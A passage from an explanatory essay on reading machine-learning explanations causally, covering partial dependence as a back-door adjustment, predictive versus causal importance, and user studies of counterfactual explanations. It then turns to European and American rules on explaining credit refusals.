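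where *c*ᵢ stands for person *i*'s other entries. The plot is therefore an average of counterfactuals about the model. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that it has the same form as Pearl's "back-door" formula for the average effect of an intervention:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x)] = \sum_{c} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, c]\, P(c)$$

If the model returns the true expected outcome, the plot shows the causal effect of X on Y when the other features meet two conditions. None of them can be an effect of X, and together they must block all confounding, which means roughly that no common cause can still make X and Y vary together once we hold these features fixed.

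Suppose that half of a school's students find maths hard. Their average score is 8 without tutoring and 10 with it, while the other students average 14 without tutoring and 16 with it. Tutoring therefore adds 2 points on average in both groups. The school tutors 80 per cent of the struggling students and 20 per cent of the others, and nothing else affects both tutoring and grades.

| | Tutored | Not tutored | Difference |
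|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average grade | 11.2 | 12.8 | −1.6 |
| Partial dependence | 13 | 11 | +2 |

Tutored students do worse because most of them were already struggling before tutoring. The plot corrects for this by averaging over the same mixture of students in both columns. If the school had not recorded who was struggling, the model could use only the tutoring entry, and the plot would also show −1.6.

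Partial dependence uses marginal averaging, but Freiesleben and colleagues recommend conditional averaging for scientific questions because it avoids unrealistic inputs. Conditional averaging would give −1.6 here, which correctly describes the difference between the two groups' grades but not the effect of tutoring. Marginal averaging gives that effect, provided that the model's predictions are accurate for the rarer combinations. If the school had never tutored a strong student, the 16 would be an extrapolation.

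Suppose another school gives tutoring to half its students by lottery, so there is no confounding. Tutoring raises the share of students who finish their homework from 20 to 70 per cent. Students score 10 points, plus 4 if they finish their homework and 1 if they have tutoring. The average score is 13.8 with tutoring (10 + 1 + 0.7 × 4) and 10.8 without (10 + 0.2 × 4), so tutoring adds 3 points on average.

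A good model trained on both tutoring and homework will learn the rule 10 + tutoring + 4 × homework. Across the school, 45 per cent of students finish their homework. The plot keeps this share fixed, so the average predicted grade rises only from 11.8 without tutoring to 12.8 with it. Homework is a mediator, meaning that tutoring affects grades through it, and holding it fixed removes two-thirds of the effect. Deleting the homework entry and retraining the model would give the correct effect of 3 points, but the model would then predict individual grades less well.

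The remaining 1 point is the direct effect of tutoring, which can be interesting in itself. Zhao and Hastie give an example in which direct and total effects appear to have opposite signs. In data on 506 areas around Boston, homes further from the main employment centres were worth more. But when Zhao and Hastie varied only the distance, a model's predicted prices fell as distance increased, with most of the fall very close to the centres. They suggest that people will pay more to live near the centre if everything else is equal, but that problems such as crime make central areas less attractive.

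In the pneumonia case, asthma led to intensive care, which improved survival. If that explains the whole pattern, the records may correctly reflect the total effect of asthma, since asthma and the care it prompted together lowered the risk of death. But knowing this total effect doesn't help anyone decide whether to provide that care.

Zhao and Hastie also studied 39,797 online news articles. Articles with the most emotional titles got up to 30 per cent more shares, but the partial dependence plot showed an effect of no more than 10 per cent. They treated all the other features as possible confounders because editors usually choose titles late. The 10 per cent figure is a causal estimate only if those features cover everything that affects both the title and the number of shares. Zhao and Hastie say such plots should not replace experiments or carefully designed observational studies.

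#### What we can learn without the full causal diagram

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, assume less knowledge of the causal diagram. They change one input from 0 to 1 in every record, keep the others fixed and average the change in the prediction. They prove that this average is nonzero for direct causes of the outcome and zero for all other inputs, under four conditions. The model must reproduce the true probabilities, the data must include every relevant variable, no input may be an effect of the outcome, and the data must show no independence between variables beyond what the causal diagram implies.

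Researchers can often check the condition about effects of the outcome, because they usually know which features came before the outcome. The theorem covers only direct causes, so if tutoring helped only through homework, its average would be zero. The average can apparently also be zero for a direct cause that raises the outcome for half the people and lowers it by the same amount for the rest, so checking the individual changes as well is safer. If the data omit some causes of the outcome, the method can select features that have no effect on it.

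### Predictive importance and causal importance

Scientists often want a ranking of features instead of a plot. *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows how a ranking can mislead, using a causal diagram in which the outcome and one feature both affect a second feature. A bathroom scale has this structure, because its reading is a person's body weight plus the weight of their clothes. If we want to predict body weight from the reading and the clothes, the perfect predictor is

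$$f = \text{reading} - \text{clothes}$$

In one example, heavy clothes lower a model's prediction of a person's weight, although clothes have no effect on body weight and may not even be correlated with it. A negative score can mean that a feature lowers the outcome, or only that the model uses it to correct another feature. *cc-Shapley* concludes that, without causal knowledge, the hope of making discoveries from such scores is an illusion.

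In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several ways to define a feature as having no importance. The table shows how these definitions apply to the clothes example and to a version of the school lottery in which tutoring works only through homework, if we assume that the models are perfect and that heavier people don't wear heavier clothes.

| Definition | The feature is irrelevant if ... | Clothes | Tutoring |
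|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | changing only this input never changes the prediction | relevant | irrelevant |
| Marginal | it is unrelated to the outcome when considered alone | irrelevant | relevant |
| Conditional | it adds no information to the other features | relevant | irrelevant |
| Risk-based | the best possible predictions are as good without it | relevant | irrelevant |
| Causal | setting it to another value would not change the outcome | irrelevant | relevant |

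The two columns differ in every row. A researcher studying what improves grades would drop tutoring if they kept only the features that improved the predictions.

The functional definition also has stronger and weaker versions. In the earlier example of a model whose prediction peaks at *x* = 1, a tiny change to *x* at that point barely affects the prediction, but larger changes do affect it. A method based on slopes would assign *x* zero importance for anyone at the peak. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should not substitute one importance method for another, or compare their accuracy, unless both address the same definition.

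Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, compared predictive importance, measured with TreeSHAP, and causal importance on data simulated from five small causal diagrams. Direct causes and mediators scored highly on both measures. Effects of the outcome, including one that another feature also affected, helped to predict the outcome but had no causal effect on it. A cause that worked only through a mediator had a large causal effect but little predictive importance. A feature related to the outcome only through a recorded common cause had neither kind of importance.

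Flaxman and colleagues define a feature's causal importance as

$$\tau_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = +1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = -1)]}{\sigma_Y}$$

where each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and σ is the outcome's standard deviation. To estimate it, they trained a neural network called FADO on tables of data from simulated structural causal models. They knew the true effects in each simulation, so the network could learn to estimate them from the table alone.

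The researchers then tested FADO on new simulations of the same 11 types. With linear equations, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects, compared with 0.62 for a baseline that used only each feature's correlation with the outcome. When a linear simulation included hidden common causes, FADO's correlation fell to 0.74 and the baseline's was 0.60. FADO's average error for features with no effect also rose, from 0.02 to 0.17 standard deviations of the outcome.

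FADO relies on causal assumptions, which it takes from its training simulations. If all the equations are linear and all the noise is normally distributed, data generally can't show which of two related features causes the other. In that case, FADO averages the possible answers, weighting each by how common it was in training. The tests show that it works well when the world resembles those simulations, but a scientist still has to judge whether they are similar enough.

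### Misreadings in published research

Scientists use explanations of models to draw conclusions about the world often enough for mistakes to matter. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) searched for papers in scientific fields that used interpretable machine learning and found 1,151. A language model narrowed these to 111, which the researchers read themselves. Of these, 56 used explanations of models to make discoveries about the world, 39 of them with SHAP. That is 4.9 per cent of the 1,151, and the true share may be higher because the language model could have missed some. The count does not measure how often scientists go wrong when they use explanations this way.

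The best figures on how often researchers confuse prediction with causation come from medicine, and they mostly concern ordinary statistical models. Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction or causality?*, examined 180 observational studies from leading journals in six medical fields and judged that 46, or 26 per cent, had confused the two in their aims, methods or conclusions. Of the 47 studies that set out to predict something, 14 interpreted the predictors as causes. Several noted which predictors people could change and suggested changing them to improve patients' prospects.

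One of the 180 studies developed a score for the risk of dementia and reported that a higher body mass index had "some protective effects". Ramspek and colleagues warn that readers could conclude that obesity is healthy. Low weight might predict dementia for other reasons, for instance if people lose weight in the years before a diagnosis. They compare the mistake to telling patients to stop their medication because people who take it are more likely to die.

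Rates of confusion between prediction and causality differ greatly between fields. Ramspek and colleagues found none in 30 studies from general and internal medicine journals. *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* found it in 80 per cent of 40 articles on HIV and the treatment of drug-resistant tuberculosis. The TB paper suggests that the leading journals Ramspek and colleagues examined may have had stricter editors and peer reviewers. Both results depend on judgements about what each study was trying to do.

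It is easy to make the same mistake with machine learning. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn against assuming that tools like SHAP can identify what decision-makers should change to get different outcomes. Lundberg, who helped create SHAP, co-wrote the article.

The psychologist Marco Del Giudice calls a related mistake the prediction-explanation fallacy. Researchers commit it when they use a model built for prediction to explain a phenomenon without considering that the two aims can conflict. Modellers often make a predictive model unrealistic on purpose, for example by shrinking its weights so that it doesn't fit noise. Two models can also predict equally well but suggest different explanations. In the leukaemia simulation, the Lasso and the Elastic Net divided weight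 among correlated genes differently.

Explanation methods can disagree even about a single prediction. Sarpong and Commey report a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six ways of dividing credit among features, across four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that they ranked the features identically. The top five features that a scientist reports may therefore depend as much on the choice of method as on the phenomenon.

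### Conclusions that need no causal assumptions

A model can still support several conclusions about the world without a causal diagram. If it predicts well on new cases from the same population, its features contain information about the outcome. If retraining without a feature makes the best achievable predictions worse, that feature contains information that the others don't. Laura can also estimate, with error bands, how maths grades differ between students with different Portuguese grades. We can conclude less from poor predictions, because the features may contain little information about the outcome or the model may have failed to capture it.

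We can conclude from the pneumonia model that asthmatic patients died less often than others under the care they received, and that someone should find out why. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar position held by the philosophers Zednik and Boelsen, who think explanations of models can help scientists choose which experiments to run. Suppose a model predicts diabetes from patients' features, and a counterfactual explanation shows that a different value of one feature would have lowered the prediction. A researcher could then test whether changing that feature in real patients lowers their risk. On this view, the explanation supports scientific exploration but isn't yet a scientific explanation of diabetes. This seems more reasonable than calling discovery from models an illusion, because a false lead wastes an experiment but need not produce a false conclusion.

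Some hypotheses are worth checking in the data before anyone plans an experiment. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk of death jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump, through changes in activity, health insurance and how soon people see a doctor. The second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of the model. They propose retraining the model on another sample to see whether the second jump persists. If it does, the next step would be to compare how patients just below and just above that age were treated.

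## Reading a counterfactual about the model as a claim about the world

Scientists can test what an explanation suggests by running an experiment, but a loan applicant usually has only the lender's letter. Suppose a lender uses a model to predict whether applicants earn at least £30,000 a year, and approves those who it predicts do. It refuses an applicant called Tom and tells him, "If you had rented a penthouse, you would have been approved." Tom could take this to mean any of three things:

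1. The model would have approved his file if the housing entry had been "penthouse" and every other entry had stayed the same.
2. The lender would have approved him if he had really rented a penthouse.
3. Renting a penthouse would have raised his salary.

Running the model on the changed file establishes only the first claim. The second also needs the independent-features assumption. On Tom's salary, the penthouse rent might force him to give up skiing holidays and expensive clothes, and if the model uses those too, he could still be refused. The third claim doesn't follow from the second, because an action can change a prediction without changing the outcome. People rent penthouses because they earn a lot, so even if moving into one changed the model's prediction, it wouldn't raise Tom's salary.

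Inferring from the world to the model can also fail. A master's degree might raise Tom's pay even if training had reduced the model's weight on education to zero, in which case changing his education entry would not affect the output. In the earlier loan example, a real pay rise to $85,000 would have been enough for approval, but changing the salary entry to that figure would not have been.

The lender's sentence does little to help Tom choose between the three. "You had rented" describes something he might have done, and "you would have been approved" doesn't mention a model.

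### From an office plant to a pay rise

Psychologists have reason to expect the third reading, because people often use counterfactuals to express causes. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, describe earlier research about a runner who takes a painkiller, becomes tired as a side effect and loses a race. People blame the painkiller more if they know that an alternative painkiller would not have made the runner tired than if they know that it would have.

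To find out whether explanations of a model have a similar effect, Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. A control group of 30 was told nothing about AI. A prediction group of 31 was told that an AI system had used several features to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. An explanation group of 32 was told the same and also read a counterfactual explanation for each feature, such as "If Tom had owned an office plant, the AI system would have predicted" a salary of at least £30,000.

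The study used nine features. Education and working in the public or private sector plausibly affect pay. Owning an office plant or a smart watch probably doesn't. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts, several skiing trips a year and a penthouse are more likely to be results of a high salary. The last feature was hours of sleep. For each feature, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with it to earn more, how confident they were, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of raising his salary.

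| Comparison | Expected link with salary | Willingness to recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction group against control | higher | no significant difference |
| Explanation group against prediction group | no significant difference | higher |

Learning that an AI system used a feature made people think the feature was a better predictor of salary. The explanations did not significantly strengthen that belief, but they made people more willing to recommend acting on the feature. So the explanations don't seem to have worked by convincing people that the features were better predictors. Advice about education and sector didn't differ significantly between the groups, probably because nearly everyone already thought these were worth changing.

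The effect was small. Tešić and Hahn report an η² of 0.03, which means that the group people were in accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in their answers. Much of the remaining variation presumably came from differences between features, since few people would rate an office plant as highly as a degree. The usual formula for their test gives the same figure if we enter their test statistic of 27, three groups, and 837 answers (nine from each of 93 people):

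$$\eta^2 = \frac{27 - 3 + 1}{837 - 3} \approx 0.03$$

With 93 instead of 837, the result would have been 0.28, so the test seems to have treated each person's nine answers as if they came from nine people. Someone who gives generous advice about one feature will probably do so about others, so the evidence is probably weaker than the reported significance levels suggest.

A second experiment, with 271 new participants, found the same pattern, which is reassuring even though the analysis was similar. It also tested a warning by having half of the participants in each of the three groups read a note, which they saw again before answering the questions. In the explanation group, the note said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with salary may not cause it, and that the explanations were also about correlations.

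People who read explanations were less willing to recommend acting on the features if they also saw the note. Their answers no longer differed significantly from those of people told only the prediction. The note didn't significantly change how well they expected the features to predict salary, so it weakened the causal conclusion without making them doubt the correlation.

However, the note did not return people's willingness to recommend acting on the features to what it would have been without the AI system. In this experiment, the prediction alone increased that willingness, and the note did not significantly reduce the effect. The appendix to Tešić and Hahn's preprint shows that people who read both the explanations and the note were still significantly more willing to recommend acting on the features than either control group.

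### How far the result goes

Tešić and Hahn invented the explanations, so no model had learned that office plants predict salary. A real model would rarely score someone so close to its cut-off that any one of nine separate changes would reverse the prediction. Participants who took the explanations at face value may have thought that Tom needed only a small change to cross the cut-off.

The two AI groups also received different amounts of information. The prediction group was told that they did not know how important each factor was to the system, while the explanation group learned that each factor could reverse the prediction. We therefore can't tell whether the "if" sentences affected people's advice or a plain list of the most influential features would have done the same. Another group given such a list would have distinguished these possibilities.

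Another weakness is the use of advice to measure causal belief. Someone might recommend an office plant because it is cheap and there is a small chance that it helps. The question was about acting in the hope of a higher salary, and for some features participants were told to assume that Tom had the money and time, which removes some other reasons for the advice. But participants never said whether they thought the plant would cause a pay rise, and nobody asked them what the model would predict if Tom actually bought one. The experiments therefore concern the third reading of the lender's letter and do not test the second.

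The experiments covered only salaries, which most people know something about. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large for less familiar topics. This is plausible, since people who already know that plants don't raise pay have a reason to resist the suggestion.

### What other user studies measured

Tešić and Hahn cite *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) as evidence that counterfactual explanations encourage causal interpretations, but that study did not measure such interpretations. Its 127 participants learned to predict whether an app would judge a drinker to be over the legal limit for driving. During the first 40 cases, some read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. Others read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a control group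 read only that he was over it. All the participants then predicted the app's decisions in 40 new cases without help.

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| "Because" | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's answers significantly better than the control group, but not significantly better than the "because" group. The counterfactual group was also more satisfied than the "because" group and trusted the app more. Warren and colleagues worry that people may feel better about a system without understanding it better.

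The study could not have detected participants mistaking a claim about the model for a claim about the world. The explanations didn't mention the app, and participants who took them as claims about John's body would have been right, because the app used a standard formula for blood alcohol and drinking less does lower it.

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four experiments with 731 people, using the drink-driving app and an unfamiliar one about chemical safety. Participants found counterfactual explanations more helpful than "because" explanations, but predicted the app's decisions equally well with either. When they decided for themselves whether to drive or handle a chemical, counterfactual explanations brought their choices closer to the app's.

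In the last two experiments, where the app's decisions were wrong, people agreed with it less often about alcohol than about chemicals, presumably because they knew enough about drinking to notice the errors. This fits Tešić and Hahn's expectation about unfamiliar subjects, although Celar and Byrne did not ask participants about their causal beliefs.

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports that American judges made a more basic mistake when shown counterfactual explanations for the Public Safety Assessment, a score that courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The judges almost always mistook the hypothetical changes for facts. When an explanation described how an extra pending charge would affect the score, they wanted to take the alleged crime into account. Once they understood that the charge was hypothetical, they generally ignored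 the explanation.

No user study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether counterfactual explanations change people's beliefs about causes in the world, though several studied which explanations people like. In a pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 people preferred the explanation closest to the original input only 64 per cent of the time. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared people's preferences for causal and counterfactual explanations of smart devices, and *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) examined what makes counterfactual explanations satisfying.

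Other recent studies tested understanding of the model. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, let some of their 64 participants choose which features the search could change and how heavily to weight each one. This did not improve their understanding of the model. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) did not confirm earlier findings that counterfactual explanations with a single changed value help users.

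The most relevant study is *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which found that people fill the gaps in explanations with their own assumptions. Four participants inferred a feature's effect on the prediction from the direction of the change in a counterfactual explanation. Some also assumed that a pattern in one applicant's explanation would hold for other applicants. Both are mistakes about the model, and the lender could correct them by running the model on more applications. Correcting a mistaken belief that penthouses raise salaries would require evidence about salaries.

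### What European law asks for

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In the EU Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), a phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good.

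The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data "would have led to a different result".

That is a counterfactual about the model, because it concerns the data the agency used and the result its procedure gave. The Court's account of the right supports this reading, since the right's main purpose is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. To contest a refusal, the woman needs to know how the agency treated her file. The judgment doesn't require anyone to work out what her credit score would have been if she had led a different life, and the agency would seldom know enough to do so.

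The judgment permits this kind of explanation but doesn't require it. Giving only the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the decision may not be enough, because the Court also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the procedure used. If the explanation covers only savings, the applicant won't learn that salary counted too.

The Court's wording refers only to data and results, but a company could rephrase it as "If you had earned more, we would have accepted you." That sentence is easy to read as a claim about the world. "If your file had shown a higher income and the same debts, we would have accepted you" would be closer to what the Court described.

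People may be able to contest a decision without fully understanding the explanation. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations with the European regulation in mind. Two of them thought that SHAP plots could mislead people. But the experts also thought the plots could be of some use in challenging a decision, because customers would know where to inquire further even if they didn't understand the plot.

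### What American notices ask for

American lenders who refuse credit must give the applicant their principal reasons in an adverse action notice. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

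The rule therefore requires facts about the scoring system but no counterfactual of either kind. The CFPB accepts various methods of choosing the reasons, including picking the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. For a score that adds up points, this method gives the same order as marginal Shapley values. In the earlier loan example, it would put salary first on the notice, although the smallest change that would have reversed the decision was to the savings entry. An applicant who reads the first reason as the easiest thing to change would be mistaken even about the model.

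The notices' stated purpose makes this reading more tempting. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB described them as an educational tool that lets people "take steps to improve their credit status" or correct lenders' mistakes. An applicant needs to know what the lender did with the file to correct a mistake, but to improve their credit they need to know what would happen if they changed something in their life, which the notice doesn't have to cover. The circular appears in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, but dropping guidance does not change the regulation.

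A notice that gives only "age of automobile" leaves even more for readers to fill in than a counterfactual explanation does. They may conclude that a newer car would get them the loan, or that owning one makes people more reliable. None of the user studies above tested such notices, so we don't know how often this happens.

### Wordings and warnings

A lender can rule out some of these readings by choosing its words carefully. The table shows four wordings for the applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings.

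| Wording | What a reader could still conclude |
|---|---|
| If you had earned $100,000, you would have been approved. | Any of the three claims |
| If you had earned $100,000, our model would have approved you. | Any of the three, though it names the model |
| Our model would have approved a file with a salary of $100,000 and savings of $25,000. | Mainly the claim about the model |
| The same, with a note that the lender has not worked out the effects of a real pay rise on approval or repayment. | Only the claim about the model, if the reader accepts the note |

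Nobody has compared these four wordings in an experiment, but there is some evidence about parts of them. Naming the model is not enough to prevent this misreading, since Tešić and Hahn's explanations all referred to what "the AI system would have predicted" and people still became more willing to recommend office plants. It is unknown whether the effect would have been larger without those words. The third wording follows from the definition of a counterfactual about the model, but has no direct experimental support.

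The best evidence is for the note, but participants saw it repeatedly in a short study with little else to read. A sentence at the bottom of a bank's letter might have less effect. A general note also applies equally to a degree, which may well raise someone's pay, and to an office plant. In Tešić and Hahn's experiment, people who saw the note gave lower recommendations for almost all the features. The experiment didn't measure how much harm a warning does when it discourages useful actions along with useless ones.

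Telling the judges that the changes were hypothetical corrected their mistake, but it also led them to ignore the explanations. Ignoring them may have been reasonable, since a judge has to decide about the actual defendant. A hypothetical change is more useful to an applicant who suspects an error in their file.

A lender could instead explain why a feature helps to predict the outcome. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) tested this with the word "problems", which seems negative but often appears in favourable reviews, perhaps because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. Without help, participants judged the sentiment correctly only half the time and were right about how the model should use the word only a quarter of the time. Most displays of examples, common patterns or the word's frequency in each kind of review improved these judgements. The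 study concerned what a word predicts, not whether it causes anything, so it supports this approach only indirectly.

For Tom, I would combine the two. His lender could write that its model would have approved his file with only the housing entry changed, and that the model uses this entry because people with high salaries can afford penthouses. It could add that renting a penthouse would not raise his pay. This is more useful than a general remark about correlation, but a lender can write it only when it knows why the feature predicts the outcome. Otherwise, it would have to use the general remark.
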